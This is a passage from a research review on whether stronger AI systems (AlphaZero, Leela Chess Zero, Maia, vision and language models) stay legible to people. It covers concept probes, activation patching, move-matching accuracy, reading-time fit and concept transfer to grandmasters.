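McGrath and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when choices are more evenly spread. The entropy of human first moves rose from 0.33 bits in the earliest period to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero's fell from 4.32 bits, the value for 20 equally likely moves, to between 2.76 and 3.02 in three training runs. The final levels are not quite comparable, because the self-play games included deliberate randomness, but the directions are clearly opposite.

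Most of the narrowing happened quickly, between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, when the total probability the network gave to four standard replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20 to 80 per cent. These steps overlap with the period when many concepts became readable.

Training runs also differed. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move. Two of four runs gave 93 and 89 per cent to the Berlin Defence, which grandmasters long considered slightly inferior, and the other two gave 89 and 86 per cent to the traditional pawn move. There is no major difference between them in opening theory. When two moves are about equally good, chance can determine which one a program adopts, so even someone who knows all of its concepts can't predict the choice.

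Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the paper, compared pairs of checkpoints by studying 100 randomly chosen games between each pair. He did this before seeing the other results. In his view, the network at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost to the 32,000-step version because of bad exchanges. The 64,000-step version assessed king safety better than the 32,000-step one. At 128,000 steps, the network was much better at judging which attacks would succeed, so it could accept sacrificed pieces, defend and win with the extra material.

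Kramnik's account matches the order in which the probes found concepts, and he could give it in ordinary chess vocabulary. He also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics (short sequences that force a gain) before long-term positional play. To test this, the researchers had pairs of successive checkpoints play each other in 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from positional ones. The results weakly support his view. The later checkpoint's lead was slightly larger in the tactical openings, at 365 Elo points versus 343 for the first pair and 152 versus 123 for the second.

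These comparisons all end at 128,000 steps. They suggest that an expert could follow how AlphaZero improved up to the point where the probe scores level off. No similar account covers the next 872,000 steps, when differences from human understanding would be most informative.

### What probes cannot show

A high probe score does not show that the network uses a concept, and the probe may even be detecting something else that tends to occur with it. Changing the concept and observing the result would be a natural test, but chess concepts are hard to change separately. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that cannot move out of danger without exposing its own king to check and changing many other features of the position.

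A low score is also ambiguous, because a sparse probe can miss information that the network contains. Suppose the network marks a capturable queen with a positive number on whichever square the queen occupies. A sparse probe may use only the squares where queens are captured most often, and miss capturable queens elsewhere. Some concepts about pawns scored near zero, perhaps because there are many pawns and the information is spread over many activations.

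The probes measure concepts as Stockfish's formulas define them. These formulas are a convenient stand-in for human ideas, but no grandmaster evaluates positions exactly as Stockfish does, and different versions of Stockfish disagree. Some of the probes' errors reflect this mismatch. Among the largest errors in predicting Stockfish 8's total score, the researchers found 12 positions where the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's. White could take Black's queen in all 12, and most chess players would agree with the probe's score. Stockfish's formula can ignore captures in progress because its search resolves them separately, whereas AlphaZero's network has to take them into account.

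Probes can detect only concepts that researchers already have, which is their most important limit for the question of drift. If AlphaZero had added thousands of non-human concepts after 128,000 steps, the r² for Stockfish's evaluation might not have changed. McGrath and colleagues also tried a method that needs no list of concepts, which breaks each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. Some were easy to recognise, such as a map of the squares that the opponent's pieces can reach, but most of the patterns in later layers remain unexplained. Several of the same researchers have since helped to extract new concepts from AlphaZero and teach some of them to grandmasters.

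### Testing use in Hex

One way to test whether a program uses a concept is to set up positions that require it. Lovering, Forde and colleagues did this in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) for a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and each tries to connect their own two edges of the board. A basic concept is the bridge, two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them. The pieces are effectively connected, because if the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other.

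Lovering and colleagues probed for nine such concepts at 21 checkpoints. As a control, they trained probes on boards whose cells they rearranged in a fixed way, which kept the same information but removed the meaningful patterns. They counted only accuracy above this control. For the behavioural tests, they built positions that the program could win only by replying correctly, for example by completing a bridge after the opponent attacked it.

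By the end of training, AlphaZero could use all seven patterns that help a player connect. Its results on tests of these patterns began to improve about halfway through training, before the probes became more accurate. It also passed the tests with search before the raw policy did. Lovering and colleagues infer that search found the right replies and the network learned them later, because it is trained to match the search. A study of the network alone can therefore miss a concept that the complete program already uses.

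The other two concepts were about moves to avoid. A dead cell, for example, is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, no matter who fills it. The fully trained program still played useless moves of this kind in 25 per cent of the tests, and the probes for these concepts were less accurate. In one winning position, AlphaZero took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly, so training did little to teach it a concept that mattered only for efficiency. AlphaGo played slack moves late in won games for a similar reason.

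Lovering and colleagues have only indirect evidence that the network's representation of a bridge is connected to its use of bridges, because they did not alter the representation to see whether the network's play changed. They also provide little evidence about scale. Networks with two and four layers showed the same broad patterns as the main eight-layer network, but all three won 92.2 per cent of their games as Black against the same opponent, so the study did not compare weaker players with stronger ones.

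### Looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Researchers have gone further with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, by intervening in its network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's policy network considers future moves, as people do, or relies only on how the current position looks. They switched off the program's external search and studied about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

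Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move. Then they copied the activations for one square, in one layer, from the altered run into the original one and measured how much less likely the correct move became. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player would land a piece on their following move, two turns later, reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50 per cent into 13. Patching the most important of the unrelated squares reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55.

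Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from that later square back to the square of the immediate move. Setting a single number in it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could predict the player's move after the immediate one with 92 per cent accuracy. Together, these results are much better evidence that the network uses this information than a probe alone would be. They show the network planning in a way familiar to people, by considering the move that comes after the one it is choosing.

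However, finding this mechanism does not make the network's choice predictable. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would choose if processing stopped after each layer. Often, a middle layer had the correct answer to a puzzle but the final output was wrong. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which ended in checkmate. The look-ahead mechanism worked much the same in these puzzles as in solved ones. In 97 per cent of cases, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

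About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. To explain this, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8's formulas in a different way from McGrath and colleagues. For each layer, they calculated

sum over all legal moves m of p(m) × (concept value after m − concept value before m),

where p(m) is the probability of the move at that layer. The result measures how strongly the layer's choices favour a concept, whether or not a probe can find it in the activations. Early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

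They then shifted the network's activations to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although the network now failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved. Shifts in random directions had much less effect. Something close to the human idea of safety therefore affects Leela's choices, at least in the one network used in these experiments.

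The result is discouraging for anyone who wants to predict Leela's moves from its internals. A researcher who found the winning sacrifice in the middle layers would wrongly expect the network to play it. But a chess teacher would easily recognise the network's mistake, since human players also avoid good sacrifices because they look dangerous. The complete program finds the right moves when given enough search time.

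### Do strong chess networks end in alien concepts?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, argue that AI systems become more alien as developers optimise them for performance. They studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays chess at grandmaster level without search, probing four of its 18 layers for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (well-protected squares from which a knight is hard to dislodge). The probes' accuracy reached about 85 per cent in early layers but was typically only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15.

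The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. It compares the layers of a single finished network, so it can't show what happens when a network trains for longer or becomes stronger. Both of McGrath and colleagues' explanations for fading concepts could apply here too. Lomasov and colleagues tried a more flexible probe that could have picked up more complex encodings, but it scored only 57 to 67 per cent on ordinary chess positions, compared with 77 to 86 per cent for their best simple probe. A flexible probe should do at least as well if it has enough examples, so its poor results suggest that the set of 1,500 labelled positions was too small. Also, in Leela, which has a broadly similar design, the last layers move towards king safety, a standard human chess concept.

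Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. Their accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84 to 72 per cent. The network also plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess. This is good evidence that some of its apparent concepts are tied to familiar arrangements of pieces, but that is a weakness in the network, not a sign that it has moved beyond human ideas.

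The parts of a network that affect its output can also change with skill. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes the desired Elo rating as an input. He raised the rating from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights. At each level, he removed the network's 128 attention heads (components that pass information between squares) one at a time to see which ones affected a given move.

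For forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, the average depth of the important heads increased by 0.52 to 0.88 of a layer in an eight-layer network. The shift also occurred for quiet moves and blunders. A researcher who tracks a concept at only one layer as a network improves could therefore conclude that the concept was lost when it had moved to another layer. McGrath and colleagues avoided this by probing every layer. Since Maia-3 imitates people, Litman's result applies only to differences within the human range.

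### Larger vision models

Training a model for longer can make it stronger, and so can making it larger. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) was an early test of the effect of scale in image classifiers. It measured how well people could work out what individual units, roughly single detectors within a layer, respond to. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50 per cent.

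Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 answers on 767 units from nine models. The models ranged from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million images to 400 million. When the examples were real photographs, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Scores fell sharply for all the models when the researchers chose new images that activated the units less extremely.

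GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the clearest network among the examples behind Olah's curve. The rise in clarity he noticed therefore seems to have stopped there. But most differences between the models were not statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence of a plateau than of a second fall. Models whose decisions were more like people's also did not have more interpretable units, which is further reason to treat human-like behaviour and interpretable internals separately.

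### Larger language models

Language models have too many neurons for people to examine individually. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to do it. GPT-4 received passages of text with a neuron's activation on each word and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real values. They did this for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

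The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary of the same title. More capable models wrote better explanations, but even GPT-4's were worse than people's. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then tested GPT-4's most confident explanations by checking whether each neuron responded to every mention of the supposed concept and to nothing else. These also had high error rates.

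Part of the problem was that researchers were trying to explain individual neurons. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that researchers at Anthropic, the AI company he leads, found a few neurons with clear meanings, but most responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. Olah lists this superposition as a possible explanation for his curve. Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. These features are usually easier to understand than neurons. One feature, for example, stood for musical genres that express discontent.

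Explaining features also became much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that its method could explain 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on which model writes the explanations. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. It found that the explanations were similar to those people gave. GPT-2 had not changed, so better tools alone had made it more legible. This makes trends across model sizes hard to interpret, since a large model may seem opaque only because the tools for it are less mature.

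By 2025, Anthropic had identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them. He says larger models are more complicated. Researchers have also traced some of the links between features. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps to activate one for Austin. People can follow this circuit easily, but researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expects there to be millions. The ones they have found may also be among the easiest to understand.

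Two surveys describe the difficulty of extending detailed interpretability work to large models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the most detailed studies of circuits concern small models, often with only a few layers, and that their manual methods are unworkable for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives three reasons why models with 70 billion parameters or more are harder to analyse: components in different layers can interact in many more ways, each output may depend on more components at once, and superposition may be more severe. The third is a hypothesis. All three mainly concern the amount of work involved, and a model could be too large for anyone to understand even if it consisted entirely of human concepts.

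*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It built a module into the network during training to keep its representations understandable to people, rather than examining finished models. The study trained two families of language models, with and without this module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. All four measures of interpretability improved with scale, and the module made only a small, fixed change to the rate at which the models' performance improved.

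They used the trends from the small models to predict the results for a model with 8 billion parameters. Their forecast of its performance was close, but they report only that their interpretability forecasts stayed within the range of possible values. The result supports the idea that legibility depends on how developers train a system as well as on how capable it is. However, it concerns only internal representations, and the models were far smaller than the largest ones.

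## How often machines choose what people choose as they get stronger

A network can contain familiar concepts and still make unfamiliar choices, so researchers have to measure the choices directly, usually by move-matching accuracy. AlphaGo Zero is a good program to start with because it had no human games to copy.

### AlphaGo Zero and professional moves

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described two training runs in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Both began with random play. The first lasted three days and 4.9 million games of self-play. The second lasted 40 days and 29 million games, and used a network about twice as deep. For comparison, they trained a network with the same design as the first run's to imitate human moves from games on KGS, an online Go server. They measured how often each network gave its highest probability to the move that a professional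 had played.

| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% |
| Self-play, 40 days, larger network | 51.3% |

A Go position often has more than 200 legal moves, so the self-play networks' agreement with professionals shows that they had independently learned a large part of professional play. The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better but played worse, and the self-play program beat it within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

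Stronger play does not always mean less human play. The gap to the human-trained network narrowed from 5.3 percentage points to 3.0 with the second run, even though that run produced a program that won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

The second network was both larger and trained for longer, so either difference could explain the improvement. The figures also describe only the raw policy. Without search, the final network had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. With search, it reached 5,185, and DeepMind (2017) called it arguably the strongest Go player in history. The experiment therefore did not measure how often the superhuman program's final choices, made after search, matched a professional's.

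Silver and colleagues noted when five joseki, corner sequences common in professional play, first appeared during the three-day run. A first appearance is weak evidence, because the program chose the opening moves of its training games partly at random. The sequence it played most often at a given time is more informative. After 10 hours, this was a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it was a joseki that professionals also play, which begins with a corner invasion. Later the program found a new variation and preferred that.

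AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol by 36 hours of training. So it still favoured a human joseki when it was probably superhuman, and dropped it only afterwards. This is a clear example of drift, but it concerns only one sequence.

AlphaGo Zero also learned some parts of Go in a different order from people. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. Other parts of its progress were more familiar. After 3 hours it concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner, and after 19 hours its play took account of territory and influence.

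### The Maia experiments

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, ran a much larger comparison in chess. They sorted games from the chess site Lichess into nine bands by the players' ratings, from the 1100s to the 1900s, and drew 10,000 games from each band. They left out the fastest kinds of game, each player's first five moves (which people often play from memory) and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions in each band.

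They tested three families of programs. For Stockfish, they varied how far ahead it searched, from depth 1 to 15. For Leela, they used eight versions from different points in its self-play training. The third family was their own program, Maia, which consists of nine networks of Leela's type, each trained on 12 million human games from a single rating band. The table gives the accuracy of some versions in the band each predicted best.

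| Leela version | Accuracy | Stockfish depth | Accuracy | Maia trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 26.3% | 1 | 39.1% | 1100s | 50.8% |
| 1600 | 31.4% | 5 | 35.4% | 1300s | 51.8% |
| 2200 | 37.1% | 9 | 39.8% | 1500s | 52.2% |
| 2700 | 40.2% | 11 | 40.6% | 1700s | 52.7% |
| 3200 | 46.0% | 15 | 41.1% | 1900s | 52.9% |

Leela's version numbers are ratings on its own internal scale, which differs from Lichess's. Its accuracy rose at every step. The earliest versions played almost at random, so much of the rise reflects Leela learning chess. But the last step in the table, between two strong versions, still added almost 6 percentage points.

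Stockfish matched people between 33 and 41 per cent of the time, depending on its depth and the players' band. Depth 5 did worse than depth 1, and depths 11 to 15 did about equally well although they differ considerably in strength. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude that how Stockfish gets stronger is largely unrelated to how people do. Human knowledge in a program evidently doesn't guarantee human-like moves, since Stockfish, whose developers wrote its evaluation rules from human chess knowledge, matched people less often than the best version of Leela, which learned from self-play.

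Each Maia network was best at predicting the moves of players rated close to those it had trained on. Stockfish matched stronger players' moves more often than weaker players' at every depth, and each version of Leela did about equally well in all nine rating bands. Weakening either program until it loses as often as a club player therefore doesn't make it a model of that player, because its mistakes will still be different.

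McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also counted how often the programs agreed with one another. Leela 3200 chose the same move as the strongest Maia network in 63 per cent of positions, about as often as it agreed with the earlier Leela 2700. It agreed with Stockfish at depth 15 in only 47 per cent. So two strong programs can differ more from each other than one of them does from a model of amateur play. This counts against the idea that all strong systems settle on the same decisions. But Maia is easier to agree with than a real person, because it picks the move it predicts people are most likely to play, which leaves out individual quirks.

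Search made Maia less human-like. Even a small search of 10 sampled continuations lowered its accuracy in predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues found that search can improve predictions if it stays close to the network's original ones. Without that constraint, it selects moves that people miss, which makes its predictions less accurate. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports that search raised the accuracy of Allie, a later human-imitating program, only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent.

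### What a rising average can hide

Leela became more human-like as it got stronger, and Stockfish got stronger without becoming less human-like. These results contradict the simplest account of drift, in which every gain in strength makes a program play less like people.

Average agreement with human moves can rise even as a program agrees with people less often in the positions where they have most trouble following it. Suppose that 40 per cent of positions have one obvious good move and the rest leave a real choice. A weak program matches people in 80 per cent of the obvious positions and 20 per cent of the others. A stronger program matches them in 95 and 15 per cent. The average rises from 44 to 47 per cent because the stronger program overlooks fewer simple recaptures, but its agreement with people falls by a quarter where there is a real choice.

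In the Maia experiments, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Stockfish to measure how much better the best move was than the second best. All the programs predicted people's moves better when this difference was large. Maia's lead over Leela was roughly the same whether or not the best move was obvious, so Leela does not seem to be especially unlike people when the choice is hard. Detecting drift, though, would require comparing successive versions of Leela on the hard positions alone.

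The players were also mostly amateurs. The average rating on Lichess was 1525, and only a tenth of players were above 2000. When a program and an amateur choose different moves, the program's move may be strange, or the amateur may have overlooked a move that he would understand at once if someone showed it to him. Move-matching accuracy counts both as failures, but only the first is a problem for legibility. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg extended their tests to players rated up to 2500, the best versions of Leela and Stockfish began to catch up with Maia, but Maia's strongest network stayed about 5 percentage points ahead.

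Accuracy is a rather coarse measure even of likeness. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) describes an attempt to imitate particular players by further training a human-like network on each player's games. Average accuracy improved by only 0.5 per cent, which the paper treats as a sign that accuracy is a limited measure of style. If accuracy barely reflects differences in style between strong players, it could also miss a gradual change in a program's style.

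### Stronger networks and stronger players

Leela has improved a great deal since 2020. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, tested several recent Leela networks without search. One of them, BT4, matched the human move in about 43 per cent of the 11.3 million positions in the published Maia test set. This isn't directly comparable with the older figure of 46.0 per cent, which comes from the single rating band where Leela did best, because the published set covers a wider range of ratings and includes some moves made in a hurry. The original Maia networks scored 51.2 per cent on the same 11.3 million positions, so the gap between Leela and Maia has probably not changed much.

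Larger Leela networks matched human moves about as often as smaller ones. Siu and Istead compared networks with 100, 120 and 210 million parameters on 25,000 positions from games played over the board between 2020 and 2024. All three matched 47.7 per cent of the moves, and the differences between them, at most a tenth of a percentage point or so, were smaller than the sampling error of about 0.3 points. Size is only a rough guide to strength, but the match rate seems to have reached a plateau.

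The level of the human players made a much bigger difference. The next table leaves out the first five moves by each side and compares BT4 with the best of the models trained on human games.

| Players | BT4 (self-play) | Best human-trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess, rated 900 to 1100 | 33.6% | 48.1% | 14.5 points |
| Lichess, wide range of ratings | 40.4% | 54.9% | 14.5 points |
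| Over-the-board games | 50.7% | 56.9% | 6.2 points |

BT4, the self-play network, was 10 percentage points more accurate on over-the-board games than on the wide range of Lichess games. Over-the-board moves are not simply easier to predict, since some human-trained models did somewhat better on them and others did worse, so BT4 really is closer to these players. It even predicted their moves better than two models built to imitate people. The original Maia networks scored 45.2 per cent, and *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), a single network designed for players of all levels, scored 48.5. The original Maia was at a disadvantage because none of its networks had trained on players as strong as most of these.

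As people get better at chess, they more often choose the same moves as a program that learned without them. Jacob and colleagues' results with search suggested the same. But the over-the-board games come from many kinds of tournament, and none of these tests isolates the world's best players. If superhuman programs are moving away from human play, the shift should be easiest to see in a comparison with people who rarely miss the obvious moves.

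Better models of human play have also shown that Leela's score of 46 per cent, which looked close to the limit in 2020, falls well short of it. Nobody can predict every human move, because two players of equal strength will often choose differently in the same position, so the best human-trained model gives a rough idea of how high a score can go. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tested such models on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. The original Maia scored 51.6 per cent, Allie 55.7 and their own Maia-3 57.1. The improvement was largest for highly rated players.

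Monroe and colleagues used the same network design to make Leela over 100 Elo points stronger. They conclude that strength and compatibility with people need not be opposing goals. Their results support this for network design, but they trained one network on human games and another on Leela's, so the results do not show that a single policy can serve both goals.

Siu and Istead have an encouraging result on the separate question of how much information about human play a superhuman network already contains. They froze one such network, BT4, and attached a second, trainable branch that began as a copy of BT4's layers. The branch also takes in a written description of the game, such as the players' ratings, and adjusts what BT4 computes. BT4 alone matched 42.6 per cent of moves in a sample of the Maia test set. After training on fewer than 800,000 human positions, the combined system matched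 53.6 per cent, more than the original Maia (50.7) or Maia-2 (52.5), which had trained on over 9 billion positions.

Some of the improvement comes from knowing the players' ratings, and the new branch is large enough to learn a lot by itself. But so few examples would probably not have been enough unless BT4 already represented most of what matters for predicting people. This fits McGrath and colleagues' finding that human concepts are represented in AlphaZero. A self-play network may choose differently from people mainly because it gives familiar considerations different weights.

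### Reading times

Language models allow a similar comparison outside games. When people read, they slow down at words they did not expect. A language model gives every possible next word a probability p, and the surprisal of the word that actually follows is

−log₂ p.

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. If a model's expectations resemble a reader's, its surprisal should help predict how long people spend on each word.

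Oh and Schuler (2023) tested this in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* with two sets of human reading times. In one, people pressed a key to reveal each word of a story. In the other, a camera tracked people's eyes as they read newspaper articles. Among five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models, the largest with 66 billion parameters, the better a model predicted text, the worse it fit the reading times.

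Larger models consistently underpredicted how long people take to read names, apparently because the models had been trained on so much text that they could predict the names easily. In a follow-up, *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data Amount, and Surprisal's Fit to Reading Times* (2024), Oh, Yue and Schuler found that the effect was strongest for the rarest words, which large models predict too well to resemble a human reader.

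The decline starts partway through training. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best with About Two Billion Training Tokens* (2023), Oh and Schuler found that the fit to human reading times first improves and then gets worse. It peaks at about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a tiny amount by the standards of modern models. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) found that even fairly small models beat people at guessing the next token. Most of the decline therefore probably happens in models that are already better than people at this narrow task, but the two papers used different models, so they cannot show exactly where it begins.

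Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues challenge the conclusion that large models process language in a less human way in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025). They calculated next-word probabilities from the middle layers of models as well as the last one, and found that the middle layers of large models fitted human data at least as well as small models did. The final output can differ from people more than the earlier stages do, as with the chess puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong.

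A poorer fit to reading times is also a mild kind of drift. Someone who sees a model correctly predict an obscure surname may be impressed, but can still easily understand and check the answer.

### Recognising objects

In vision, the direction of the trend depends on what researchers compare. Two systems that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on whether an image is easy or hard in 82 per cent of cases by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). To correct for this, researchers calculate error consistency:

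(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

It is 0 when two systems make independent errors and 1 when they fail on exactly the same images.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) used this measure in *Partial Success in Closing the Gap between Human and Machine Vision*. They collected 85,120 judgements from 90 people on distorted or unusual images, such as silhouettes and pictures with added noise, and tested a wide range of models on the same images. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the image sets, but they made different errors from people and agreed closely with each other. In many cases, models trained on 10 to 1,000 times as many images made errors more like people's.

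Comparisons of how models reach their answers are less favourable. In *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2022), Fel, Felipe and colleagues compared the parts of an image that matter to people with the parts that affect a model's answer. Across 84 models, they found a trade-off between accuracy and how closely these parts matched. In *Performance-Optimized Deep Neural Networks Are Evolving into Worse Models of Inferotemporal Visual Cortex* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues found that as models became more accurate, they became worse at predicting how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to images.

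This trade-off can be avoided. When Fel and colleagues added a training objective that rewarded models for relying on the same parts of an image as people do, the models became more human-like and more accurate. As in chess, how closely a model matches people depends on its training objective as well as its level of performance.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained over 600 models under controlled conditions for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. As the models grew, their choices kept becoming more like people's and monkeys', while their similarity to brain activity levelled off. This is less contradictory than it seems, because a model can give the same answer as a person for different reasons, and because the controlled models were mostly less capable than the large commercial ones, where a decline in similarity would be most likely.

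*Better Artificial Intelligence Does Not Mean Better Models of Biology* (2025), a later review by Linsley, Feng and Serre, argues that models' likeness to primate vision rose with their accuracy for years, then levelled off and in some cases fell as they reached or passed human accuracy.

### Where the turning point lies

Vision therefore provides the best evidence for a turning point near human performance, but only in models' strategies and internal responses. Their final answers have probably kept becoming more human-like. In reading, models' similarity to people peaks early and then clearly falls, perhaps soon after they overtake people at predicting text.

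In chess, a self-play network matches human moves more often as it learns, rather than less often, before levelling off at about 43 per cent for online players and 48 per cent for over-the-board players. The Go figures rise too, although AlphaGo Zero eventually abandoned at least one professional joseki (a standard corner sequence). These results may partly reflect testing the networks without search, since a raw network is much weaker than the complete program and may not be far above the best people.

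Machines' choices therefore don't always become steadily less like people's as the machines get stronger. In chess and Go, they may still become somewhat less alike once machines pass human level. A fairly simple experiment could reveal this by comparing the moves that successive versions choose after a full search with those of elite players, in positions with several good moves.

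## Experiments with people who learn from or play alongside superhuman systems

Move-matching studies compare a program with people who haven't learned from it, so a low score may only mean that nobody has studied its ideas yet. A better test is to teach people those ideas and see how they do on new positions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this with four of the world's best chess players in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

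### Looking for concepts that people lack

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked, whereas earlier probes had looked for concepts that people already had. They first checked whether AlphaZero's games might contain such concepts. They took 17,184 positions from its games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and ran them through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they put the activations in a matrix with one row per position and calculated its rank, the number of linearly independent rows. They treated this as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

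In the last layer of the network's main body, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters', a difference of about 5 per cent. In the part that chooses moves, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw descriptions of the boards had almost the same rank (728 and 730), so a greater variety of positions does not seem to explain the higher ranks for AlphaZero's games.

This is only weak evidence of superhuman concepts. The network trained on AlphaZero's own games, so it may distinguish more finely between positions like the ones in those games, whether or not people understand them. Rank also counts every independent direction equally, even if it matters little for play.

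To find particular concepts, Schut and colleagues took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points and kept the positions where they preferred different moves. These positions probably depend on something AlphaZero learned late in training. In each one, its search produced a continuation that it chose and others that it rejected. The researchers assumed that some concept explained the choice, and represented it as a vector v with mostly zero entries. If z⁺(t) stands for the network's activations t moves into the chosen continuation and z⁻(t) for those in a rejected one, v has to satisfy

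v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t.

The concept is always at least as present in the line AlphaZero prefers as in the alternatives. For concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They ignored continuations that AlphaZero rated about as highly as the chosen one, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes tests of this method on concepts people already know. For a set of puzzles on strategic themes, the inequality held in about 92 per cent of new cases. Shifting AlphaZero's activations along a concept's vector also helped it solve more puzzles on that theme, so the vectors for known concepts capture something that affects its play.

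### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

Many candidate vectors fitted only one position or represented something familiar. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn them. For each candidate, they collected positions in which the vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one, and randomly divided these into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions. They trained it to reduce the KL divergence between the teacher's move probabilities and its own on the training set, then counted how often the two chose the same move on the test set.

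Students learned much more from the concept lessons than from a control set of random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the reported examples, 50 passes through a small set of positions brought a student to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. The requirements at this stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

The novelty filter used the matrices from the rank comparison. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each concept's vector from k directions found in human games, and then from k directions found in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

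(error using the human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions).

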